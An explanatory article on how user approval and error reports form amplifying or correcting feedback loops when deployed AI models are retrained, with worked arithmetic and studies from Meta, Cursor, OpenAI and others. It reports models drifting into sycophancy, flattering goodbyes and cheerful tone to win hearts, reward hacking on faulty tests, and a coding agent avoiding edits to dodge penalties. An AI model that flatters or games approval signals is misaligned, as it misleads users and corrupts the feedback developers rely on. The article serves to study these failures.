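# Positive and negative feedback loops in deployed AI systems: how user approval and error reports shape later versions of a model

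## What the two kinds of feedback loop are

Companies that offer chatbots, coding assistants and other public AI systems keep changing them after release, partly by using data from the people who use them. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, keep or delete suggested code, send complaints, or simply carry on talking. The developer turns some of this record into training data for the next version, and users react to that version in turn. A system's behaviour today therefore affects its behaviour weeks or months later. Engineers call this kind of arrangement a feedback loop, and they had developed a good deal of theory about such loops long before chatbots existed.

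A feedback loop is a closed chain of causes in which a system's outputs become inputs that change its later outputs. Åström and Murray (2006), in the control engineering textbook *Feedback Systems*, use "feedback" for two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. Martin (1997), in the MIT teaching paper *An Introduction to Feedback*, describes it more simply as a signal that travels along a chain of causes until it affects itself again. Martin's example is a room in a cold spell. If the temperature drops and people put on sweaters, the chain stops there, because sweaters don't change the room's temperature. If the drop trips a thermostat that starts the furnace, the furnace heats the radiators and the room warms up, which closes the chain.

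*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) identifies a feedback loop through a model only where the model's own decisions affect the data it next learns from. For example, a bank finds out about repayment only from people it lent money to, so its lending model's past decisions determine which repayment data it can learn from later. Similarly, users can rate only the answers a chatbot gave. Retraining alone does not create a loop. A forecasting model retrained every month on weather records changes over time, but its forecasts do not affect the weather.

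The two kinds of feedback loop differ in how they affect a deviation, meaning a departure from some reference level. An amplifying loop, which engineers call positive feedback, pushes the deviation further in the same direction. Martin describes a flask of bacteria in which more cells mean more cell divisions. If the number of cells doubles every half hour, 100 cells become 25,600 in four hours. A correcting loop, or negative feedback, pushes against the deviation and so tends to shrink it. Thermostats work this way, as did the governor on early steam engines. When the engine ran too fast, the governor's two spinning balls moved apart and a linkage closed the throttle.

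A correcting loop needs parts that a reinforcing loop, such as bacteria multiplying in a flask, does not. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), an essay by the systems analyst Donella Meadows, lists a goal, a device that detects departures from it, and a mechanism that responds. For an AI model, these would be a standard for a good answer, a way to notice bad ones, and a retraining procedure. User reactions can serve as the detector but not as the standard, though developers are sometimes tempted to use them as both.

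### Praise is not positive feedback

In everyday speech, positive feedback is praise and negative feedback is criticism. In engineering, the terms describe only whether a loop amplifies or dampens a change. Confusion between the two senses also appears in the research literature. Pagan and colleagues point to a paper that uses "negative" for a loop in which prison cuts people off from finance and so makes them more likely to reoffend. That loop is positive in the engineering sense, despite its bad result, because it is amplifying.

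Approval signals and error reports can each drive either a positive or a negative feedback loop. An approval signal is any user reaction that the developer treats as a sign of satisfaction, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, a kept edit or a continued chat. An error report is any notice that an output was wrong, from a thumbs-down to a failure that an inspector finds.

| | Correcting loop | Amplifying loop |
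|---|---|---|
| **Approval signals** | Users reward a new, more accurate style, and the next version makes fewer of the old mistakes | Users reward flattery, and the next version flatters more and collects more rewards |
| **Error reports** | Users report a wrong date, the next version gets it right, and the reports stop | Users complain about refusals, each version refuses less, and in the end the model gives way to everything |

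In the refusal case, people object when the model turns down their requests, but someone who gets help with a dangerous request has no reason to report it. Complaints therefore keep pushing toward fewer refusals even after the model has passed the sensible level, and they multiply if each concession leads users to expect another. The loop in the accurate-style case counts as correcting, even though praise could be said to "amplify" the style, because the deviation that matters is the distance from the truth, which shrinks. Classifying a loop therefore requires first choosing what to measure and the reference point to measure it from.

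Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has seen something like both of the less familiar cases. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training an autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions, in order to reduce distracting ones. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so approval and its absence corrected an excess of suggestions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a case in which penalties made the company's coding agent, Composer, less willing to edit code. The model could not be penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Nothing in the reward counteracted this, and editing fell until the team noticed and changed the reward.

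### The arithmetic of a loop

Let d(t) be the deviation after t rounds of retraining: say, how far the share of flattering answers lies above the level that the developer wants. Suppose that each round adds g times the current deviation. Then

d(t+1) = d(t) + g·d(t) = (1+g)·d(t),

and after t rounds d(t) = (1+g)^t · d(0). The number g is the strength of the loop, and its sign gives the kind: above zero the loop amplifies, below zero it corrects. Starting from a deviation of 1, four values of g give four quite different histories.

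| Round | g = 0.2 | g = −0.5 | g = −1.5 | g = −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −3.38 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.031 | −0.031 | −7.59 |

With g = 0.2, the deviation grows slowly at first and exceeds 6 after ten rounds. With g = −0.5, each round halves the remaining deviation. With g = −1.5, each correction is 1.5 times the size of the error, so the model overshoots the target but ends up closer to it, and the swings die out. With g = −2.5, each correction leaves a larger error than before. The mathematics tutorial *First-order difference equations* gives the general rule that the deviation dies away only if 1+g lies between −1 and 1, so g must be between −2 and 0. Setting g to exactly −1 would remove the deviation in one round, but a developer who does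 not know the true size of the error is unlikely to manage this.

In a deployed model several loops usually act on the same behaviour, and in this simple setting their strengths add up. If approval contributes 0.2 and error reports contribute −0.1, the net is 0.1 and the deviation still grows. If error reports contribute −0.5 instead, the net is −0.3 and the deviation shrinks. Meadows argues that weakening an amplifying loop usually does more good than strengthening the correcting ones, and compares it to slowing a car down instead of asking for better brakes.

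A steady push from outside the loop, such as a rating form that always favours long answers, may also add a constant amount b to the deviation each round, so that d(t+1) = (1+g)·d(t) + b. With a stable correcting loop, the deviation then settles at −b/g rather than zero. If b is 0.1 and g is −0.5, the model settles 0.2 away from its target; if g is −0.1, it settles 1.0 away. If there is no correction (g = 0), the deviation grows by b every round. Composer's one-way incentive to avoid editing is closer to this last case than to true amplification, although the two would be hard to tell apart on a chart of the first few rounds.

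All of this assumes that each correction is based on the current deviation, which is no longer true when there is a delay. Meadows recalls a shower in an old London hotel where the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap, so she went from scalding to freezing and back. Someone in that position keeps turning the tap because the earlier turns have not yet taken effect, and then all the effects arrive together. A developer does the same by training version five on complaints about version three when version four has already fixed the fault. The second correction then pushes the model past the target.

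Suppose each correction is based on the deviation one round earlier, and the first round passes before any reports come in. With g = −0.5, which never overshot without the delay, the deviation now runs 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25 before it fades. With g = −1.5, which settled without the delay, it runs 1, 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.63, and the swings keep widening. The effect of a delay depends on its length relative to how fast the behaviour is changing. A two-month delay may do no harm if the fault hardly changes from one version to the next.

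The share of flattering answers cannot go above 100%, so its growth must eventually level off. Pagan and colleagues note that amplifying feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, such as the one the equation above describes. A ceiling can hold an amplifying loop steady, possibly at a very bad level. The same system can also amplify under some conditions and correct under others, so a single value of g describes, at best, its behaviour under one set of conditions. It is still reasonable to model retraining as a sequence of rounds. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) does so for whole distributions of data instead of a single number. One of its results is that residuals, the gaps between predictions and recorded outcomes, tend towards zero in an amplifying loop. Falling error on data that the deployed system helped to produce may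 therefore result from the loop and does not prove that the model has improved.

### Once round the cycle

A round begins when the developer serves a version of the model to users. For any question, the model assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and the software uses those probabilities to pick one. Researchers call the model in training the policy when they treat it as this set of probabilities. Users react to the answers, the developer's software records their reactions, and someone decides which reactions to use.

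The next step is training, which changes the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model examples of good answers and adjust the weights to make similar answers more likely. The examples may come from human writers or from other models. Developers can also use a corrected error report directly as an example, by pairing the question with the answer the model should have given.

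Opinions about answers shape a model through more steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is a separate model that learns to predict how people would rate an answer, typically from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. It can then score any number of answers that no person has read, though it makes mistakes of its own.

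In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes answers to a set of prompts, a reward model or some other signal scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the considerations behind its reward signals, and stresses that their relative weighting shapes the result. The influence of user approval therefore depends partly on how much weight the developer gives it.

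Left to itself, reinforcement learning can carry the policy a long way in pursuit of a flawed score. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where the reference model is commonly the policy as it stood before this stage began, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The penalty restrains good and bad changes alike. It also restrains them only relative to the chosen reference. If the developer takes each released version as the reference for the next round, the allowance starts afresh every time, and a long series of small permitted steps can still add up to a large drift.

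Before release, the developer tests the candidate on fixed sets of questions, partly to find regressions, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Many companies also run an A/B test, a randomised comparison in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. If the candidate passes, the developer releases it to all users and the next round begins.

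The length of a round varies widely. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly the first year after launch, while Cursor can take Composer through the whole cycle in about five hours. A short round lets a developer train on on-policy data, meaning data from the version being trained, which removes much of the delay that causes overshoot. It also allows far more rounds in a month, so the effect of a g of 0.2 per round accumulates much faster when there are several rounds a day.

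### Changes that leave the weights alone

Some feedback changes a model's behaviour without any training. Within a conversation, everything the user has written is part of the input to the next answer. *COBALT* (2026), a study of code-writing models, gave models faulty test results and found that even recent ones were still sensitive to them, although the task was to stand by correct programs. The study treats this as a form of reward hacking (raising the measured reward in ways the designers did not want) and distinguishes it from the form that arises in training. The model's weights do not change, so a new conversation starts without the bad feedback.

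Stored memory lasts longer, so a chatbot that keeps notes on a user can grow steadily more agreeable towards that person while its answers to everyone else stay the same. Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made its effects worse, but had no evidence of a broad increase. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, affects all users at once, and the developer can rewrite it in minutes. OpenAI changed its system prompt to contain the April 2025 GPT-4o update before withdrawing the update.

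The feedback loops that shape later versions of a model work by changing its weights. A change outside the weights disappears when the conversation closes, the user clears the memory or the developer edits the prompt, whereas a change in the weights affects every user and is the starting point for later training. A conversation can still affect the weights if it is used as training data. For example, if a user talks a chatbot into agreeing with a false claim and gives the answer a thumbs-up, and the developer later trains on that exchange, the concession becomes part of the next model.

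## Choosing which user reactions to collect

Developers can record reactions that users give deliberately, such as a thumbs-up or a completed complaint form. They can also record by-products of ordinary use, such as whether someone keeps a suggested line of code, asks for a second attempt or comes back the next day. Deliberate reactions are easier to interpret, but few users give them.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's own programmers, covering 372 people and about 36,000 messages. The programmers rated only about 200 answers, or 0.6%. When the researchers instead used a language model to classify the mood of each follow-up message, they found satisfaction or annoyance in about 8% of messages, and annoyance was about seven times as common as satisfaction.

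The share of users who have ever given feedback looks much higher than the share of answers that receive it. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76.0% had at some time pressed a thumbs button, 62.9% had rated an answer after regenerating it, and 29.0% had sent a written comment. They sought out people who gave feedback, so the figures are better for comparing the popularity of the three options than for estimating how many ChatGPT users give feedback.

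*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company tried five signals: thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback, heart reactions (which Meta has also tested as a training reward) and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. Developers can also look for feedback in the conversation itself. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read a sample of public chat logs and found that users commented on the previous answer in 77 of 223 conversations.

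| Signal | What triggers it | How common it is | When it arrives | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and emoji reactions | The user presses a button under an answer | 0.6% of messages at Google (Nam and colleagues) | Within moments, or only at the end of the chat | Few people rate, and they favour final answers and goodbyes |
| Written comments | The user opens a form and types | 29.0% of surveyed users had ever sent one (Cooper and Zafiroglu) | Within minutes | Experienced AI users write more; one comment may mix praise and blame |
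| Regenerated answers | The user asks for another attempt | 62.9% of the same users had ever rated one | Soon after the first answer | Some users only want variety |
| Kept or deleted edits | The user accepts, rejects or later removes a suggestion | Almost every suggestion shown | Seconds for acceptance, longer for deletion | Users keep faulty code they haven't checked; a model can avoid rejection by suggesting less |
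| Continued chats | The user sends another message within a set time | Every answer gives a yes or no | Up to ten minutes at Meta | Frustrated users carry on too |
| Return visits | The user comes back | Every user gives a yes or no | Days or weeks | Many other causes, and no single answer to credit or blame |
| Complaints and corrections in the next message | The user objects, corrects or rephrases | Feedback of some kind in 77 of 223 chats (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | With the next message | Software misses many cases; some requests reflect one person's taste |

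The by-products in the table are abundant because the developer records them for every answer or every user, whether or not the person meant to express an opinion. But they can be misleading, as continued chats are. In the Google logs, conversations with an annoyed user ran to about 10 turns, against about 6 for satisfied users and 4 for neutral ones, so a developer who rewarded length would have rewarded some of the assistant's worst conversations. In a companionship app, a long chat may well mean that the user is enjoying it, so the same signal can have opposite meanings in two products.

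Return visits are harder to misread in this way, but they are weak evidence about any particular answer. Nam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between programmers' average mood over four weeks and whether they used the assistant in the following four. Return visits also take a long time to collect. Cursor retrains its coding agent so often that a month's return visits would reflect many versions.

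Developers can quickly collect many records of whether users accept suggested edits, and this feedback has worked well for autocomplete. It is harder to use for chat, where a programmer may learn what they needed from an explanation and have nothing to accept.

### Who leaves a rating

Since most users never rate an answer, a developer needs to know how the raters differ from everyone else, but evidence is limited. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily ChatGPT users were more likely to give thumbs ratings, and that people who had used AI or data science tools before were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. Among the 78 respondents who had used none of the feedback options, the most common reason was that they didn't know about them (34.6%). People who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the system's performance, and social or ethical concerns were the least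 common of the listed motives.

The design of the feedback tool also affects who responds. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed the tools in 32 generative AI products and found buttons that were hard to locate, unclear wording and little attention to what users would get out of responding.

A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let s be the share of answers that satisfy users, a the rate at which satisfied users press a button, and b the rate at which dissatisfied users do. The share of ratings that are thumbs-up is then

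s·a / (s·a + (1−s)·b).

Suppose 90% of answers satisfy users, and 0.3% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users rate the answer they receive. About 0.57% of answers then receive a rating, close to the Google figure, and only 47% of the ratings are positive. If a better model raises satisfaction to 95%, the positive share rises to 66%. If satisfaction stays at 90% but a redesigned menu halves the number of dissatisfied users who find the button, the positive share rises to 64%. The developer could hardly tell the two cases apart from the ratings. Asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied would help, although some would ignore the request, and groups of users may differ in how readily they report errors.

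The mix of users who give ratings can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They warn that these conversations differ from ordinary traffic and may contain a higher share of problem cases. They also point out that as models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the rated sample. A trend in the ratings may therefore come from a change in who is rating, or why.

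Sharma and colleagues also found that conversations with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential" had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The term means a risk that the user would come away with false beliefs, or would let the chatbot make moral judgments and personal decisions that ought to rest on the user's own values. The rate was lower where users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's judgments or scripts, often because they already regretted it, but it was still above average where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Better sampling would not solve this problem, because users cannot report errors they haven't noticed and may approve of them.

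This evidence is observational. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Even so, if users recognised the less careful answers and generally disliked them, the thumbs-up rate should have been lower.

### Four distortions at Meta

Meta's engineers had enough data to train models that predict user reactions. Each model takes a conversation and the chatbot's latest answer as input, and outputs the probability u that the user will react in a particular way, such as giving a thumbs-up. The training loss is −log u if the user did react that way and −log(1−u) if not, so silence counts as a zero, whatever the reason for it. Nie and colleagues concluded that four distortions in the data made these models unsuitable as reward models, where the predicted probability would serve as the reward.

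Users often left a clarifying question unrated and gave their thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. Suppose someone asks for a birthday message, the chatbot asks who it is for, and the user replies and then likes the result. The question made the good answer possible, but in the training data the question counts as a failure and only the message counts as a success. A reward model fitted to such data gives low scores to questions and high scores to long answers, so a chatbot trained with it learns to guess what the user wants instead of asking. The reward for Cursor's Composer had the opposite effect and led it to ask too many questions.

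Thumbs-up also clustered at the end of conversations, where the chatbot tends to thank the user or wish them good night. People may press the button then because the whole conversation went well. The reward model learns only the link between approval and the warm, flattering goodbyes just before it, so it gives flattery a high score wherever it appears. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

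The balance of positive and negative labels varied widely between uses of the chatbot, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose that role-play answers earn a thumbs-up 3% of the time and images 1%. A reward model can reduce its error considerably by recognising the type of request and predicting 3% or 1% accordingly, without judging the answer. It will look accurate when tested on mixed traffic but help little in choosing between two answers to the same request. If an answer can change the type of conversation, the chatbot may also gain reward by steering an ordinary chat towards romance.

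The remaining distortion comes from the mood of earlier turns. A user who enjoyed the last ten messages is likely to approve of the eleventh even if it is mediocre, while an irritated user may show no approval of a good one. The reward models gave too much weight to this mood and too little to the latest answer, which is the only part that training can change. In reinforcement learning, a bland answer in a happy conversation would then score higher than an excellent one in a tense conversation.

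Nie and colleagues don't say how strong each of these patterns was, so readers can't rank them. In a small study, the predictions for continued chats and thumbs-up still agreed well with a reward model trained on paid annotators' judgments. Meta made that model its main source of reward and kept the two user signals as secondary scores for choosing which sample answers to train on.

### Extracting feedback from conversation

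A remark in the user's next message avoids some of these problems. It usually concerns the answer just given, and it may explain what was wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted such remarks into five types: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. They counted 101 remarks in a sample of 223 conversations, and only 9 were praise.

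To collect more, they gave conversations and a description of the five types to an open language model, Mixtral-8x7B, and asked it to quote and label any feedback. A script then checked that each quotation appeared in one of the user's messages. On the conversations they had already annotated by hand, the model flagged 134 passages, 58 of which matched the annotators' 101. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that were right) was 0.43, and its recall (the share of the annotators' passages that it found) was 0.58. It never confused praise with criticism, and many of its false alarms were debatable, such as a follow-up question that might imply the first answer was incomplete.

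Running the method on a public collection of a million conversations produced 173,859 examples, with about 15 criticisms for every piece of praise. Users have a practical reason to correct a chatbot, because the next answer may be better, but little reason to thank it. If the method was as precise on the whole collection as it was in the test, about 75,000 of the examples were correct by the annotators' standard.

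Don-Yehiya and colleagues then trained three small models on 8,448 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals had only been pretrained, so training on almost any decent chat answers might have improved them. The result therefore does not show how much choosing praised answers helped.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message in 108 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. In WildChat, a collection of everyday chats with GPT models, feedback appeared in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onward. A label that applies to nearly every late message does little to separate good answers from bad. Feedback was also harder to detect automatically in complete conversations than in short extracts. In complete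 conversations, the best prompt found only 35.9% of the feedback, with a precision of 61.1%.

Liu and colleagues also found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these requests, they saw users congratulating the model for complying when it should have refused. A developer who trained on praised answers without checking them would reward those failures.

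Liu and colleagues tested criticism as training data by having a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that users had criticised, either from scratch or with the user's objection included. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the rewritten answers from each of two chat collections, which made four comparisons. Including the objection gave the best score in three of the four on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it gave the worst score of the rewriting methods in all four. With WildChat data, including the objection raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 27.97 to 23.38. Liu and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which hinders it when a request is already precise.

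Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the feedback is useful and that the usual way of judging the results hides this. They first removed remarks that expressed only a personal preference. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks for pasta should not get a vegan recipe by default. A language model judged that 47.9% of the extracted feedback would apply to everyone asking the same question, and a human checker agreed with 86.1% of the verdicts in a sample.

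They then asked a large and a small model to improve the criticised answers, with and without seeing the feedback. The large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without; the small one fixed it in 53% with feedback and 26% without. But an AI judge comparing the two versions often chose the wrong one. When only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that version 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

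These fix rates should be discounted somewhat. Another AI judge decided whether each new answer had dealt with the user's remark, which favours a model that has read the remark, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with human ones (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The result is firmer for answers in which the researchers had planted an error, where the kappa was 0.81 and feedback raised the small model's fix rate from 42.7% to 77.9%. This shows that users' remarks contain information that models lack. The experiment revised single answers without changing any model's weights, so it doesn't show whether training on the remarks improves later versions.

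### Training on the words instead of a score

Choosing which user reactions to collect may be difficult partly because comments are hard to turn into numbers. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers, one correct but redundant and the other compact but full of typos. Both might score 0.8, although they need opposite corrections. Users' comments are also often mixed, emotional or unsure, and it is not obvious what score to give "I'm so happy".

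Their alternative is to train the model to reproduce each answer when given the request together with the comment that the answer received. The model thus learns which kinds of answer go with which comments. When it is in use, the developer supplies a favourable comment in advance and the model writes an answer to fit. In probabilities, for a request x, an answer o and a comment c,

P(o | x, c) ∝ P(o | x) · P(c | x, o).

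Suppose the original model writes answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and that A gets the comment "correct and short" 5% of the time and B gets it 80% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 0.045 for A and 0.08 for B, so a model asked for a "correct and short" answer should write B 64% of the time (0.08 / 0.125). In pilot experiments, this approach matched or beat two standard methods that use numerical scores.

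Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the next message directly, with no separate step to extract feedback. Their method starts from the fact that a model can usually improve an answer once it has seen the user's objection. The training program takes the original answer and calculates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) twice, once from the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next message added as a hint. The learning signal for token i is

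A(i) = log [ P(token i | conversation, next message) / P(token i | conversation) ],

where both probabilities also take account of the answer's earlier tokens. Training makes tokens with a positive value more likely and those with a negative value less likely. For example, a user may ask for a draft email and then request a more formal version. If "Hey" had a probability of 0.4 before the request and 0.1 after it, its value is log(0.25), or about −1.39, and the model becomes less likely to open work emails that way. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal and little learning takes place.

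Kleine Buening and colleagues applied this to 14,000 WildChat conversations and got about 50,000 pairs of an answer and a follow-up. They compared a collection selected for signs of feedback with a random one of the same size. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
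| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and most of them depend on selecting the conversations. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. Older GPT models wrote the answers in the training data, so none of it was on-policy, and a developer using its own model's recent conversations might do better. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the same logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from copying them.

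The method can also adapt quickly to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the retrained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. Some real users give malicious feedback, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not by itself distinguish it from honest feedback.

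## Training a model on user approval

Meta and Cursor have trained public products on user approval and published figures from live use. Meta built a reward model that predicts heart reactions, used it to train a chatbot, and compared that chatbot with an otherwise identical version trained without the heart reward. Cursor came closer to a continuous loop, releasing new versions of its coding agent as often as every five hours, each trained on reactions to the previous one.

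### Meta's heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this reaction for training because they wanted a signal that was clearly favourable or unfavourable, plentiful, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Users add a heart to only about 0.1% of messages, but the chatbot has enough traffic that this still yields hundreds of thousands of hearts.

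To check the link with satisfaction, the researchers compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. For every extra 10 percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio, the odds of staying were 1.08 times as high. The figure was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so in a group where 40% of users stay, a factor of 1.08 raises the share to about 42%.

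This is weak support for training on hearts. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate, so the regression mostly compares a few enthusiasts with everyone else. Han and colleagues controlled for first-day use of the chatbot, but people who like it immediately may leave more hearts and return more, whatever answers they get. A model that gets more hearts from the same users won't necessarily bring more of them back, and Han and colleagues published no retention figures for the models they later trained.

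They next assembled a million answers from live traffic, each with up to ten turns of conversation and a label of 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if not. A random sample of that size would have contained about a thousand hearts, so they raised the share of answers with hearts to 10%. They then gave Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's smaller language models, a new output layer that produces a single probability, and trained it on the labels. They call the resulting reward model P[Love].

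Raising the share of hearts in the training data multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so a well-fitted model gives 10% to an answer whose real chance of a heart is 0.1%, and 18% to one whose real chance is 0.2%. The scores are therefore much higher than the real heart rates, but they still rank the answers in the same order, which is enough for choosing between them.

Hearts also lack a comparison. An annotator usually judges two answers to the same question, whereas a user hearts a single answer, and that heart may reflect the answer, the topic or the user's mood. Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost without comparisons, using a public set of paired answers from Anthropic. They discarded one answer from each pair, trained on the rest as isolated successes and failures, and lost only 3% in accuracy at picking the better answer. The test was easier than learning from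 real traffic, though, because successes were about as common as failures and each label still came from a direct comparison. It therefore excluded the distortions that Meta later described in its character chatbots, such as approval clustering at the end of a chat.

On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] had an 85% chance of scoring a hearted answer above one without a heart. Its scores hardly depended on length (a correlation of 0.10). But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and many of the answers it scored highest were emotional farewells. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

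P[Love] nevertheless predicted hearts very well. Han and colleagues ran ten earlier chat models on the same 10,000 prompts, averaged each model's scores, and compared the averages with how much each model had changed the rate of hearts in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. Meta had not trained any of the ten directly for hearts, however, so the correlation may not hold once a model is trained to produce answers that score well.

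### What training for hearts changed

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the larger Llama 3 70B. All three weighted a helpfulness reward, based on annotators' comparisons, at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. Those for safety were hostile requests, and those for hearts came from live traffic. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and the training program updated the model using the best-scoring answer, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. About 10,000 training steps took one to two days on 256 GPUs. In the A/B test that followed, each version answered at least a million prompts.

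| | No hearts (weight 0) | Moderate (0.1) | Aggressive (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live heart rate | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. The interval for the moderate version is 0.7% to 19%, which barely excludes zero. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users, not individual prompts, to each version, and one user can leave many hearts. Accounting for this would probably widen the intervals, and the moderate version's gain might no longer be statistically significant.

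Heart reactions from users and P[Love] scores still rose together under direct training, so the reward model still predicted hearts. The problem was using hearts to measure how good the answers were.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret, because adding a constant to every helpfulness score would change them without changing any ranking. The helpfulness model uses a Bradley–Terry scale, on which the chance that one answer beats another is 1/(1+e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. The average gaps were 0.07 and 0.25, so the version trained without hearts would win roughly 52% of comparisons with the moderate version and 56% with the aggressive one.

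The lower score from a model of annotators' preferences is hard to attribute simply to a difference between what annotators and ordinary users want. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive one sometimes answered a series of gibberish messages with repeated goodbyes. Whether the lower score is a real loss still depends partly on whose judgment counts. Han and colleagues argue for training on hearts because annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not want what ordinary users want.

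The goodbyes came from the training data. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. P[Love] learned this association, and the model trained to score well on it then said goodbye in conversations that were not over.

But the goodbyes can explain little of the gain. About 2.1% more answers contained the word in the aggressive version than in the baseline, and if each of them earned twice the usual number of hearts, the total would rise by only about 2%. Most of the 28% must have come from something else, most likely tone. Han and colleagues found that the heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their answers were about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Tone is harder to measure than the number of goodbyes.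 Han and colleagues used a sentiment classifier and read samples, a method they consider too coarse to catch subtler changes.

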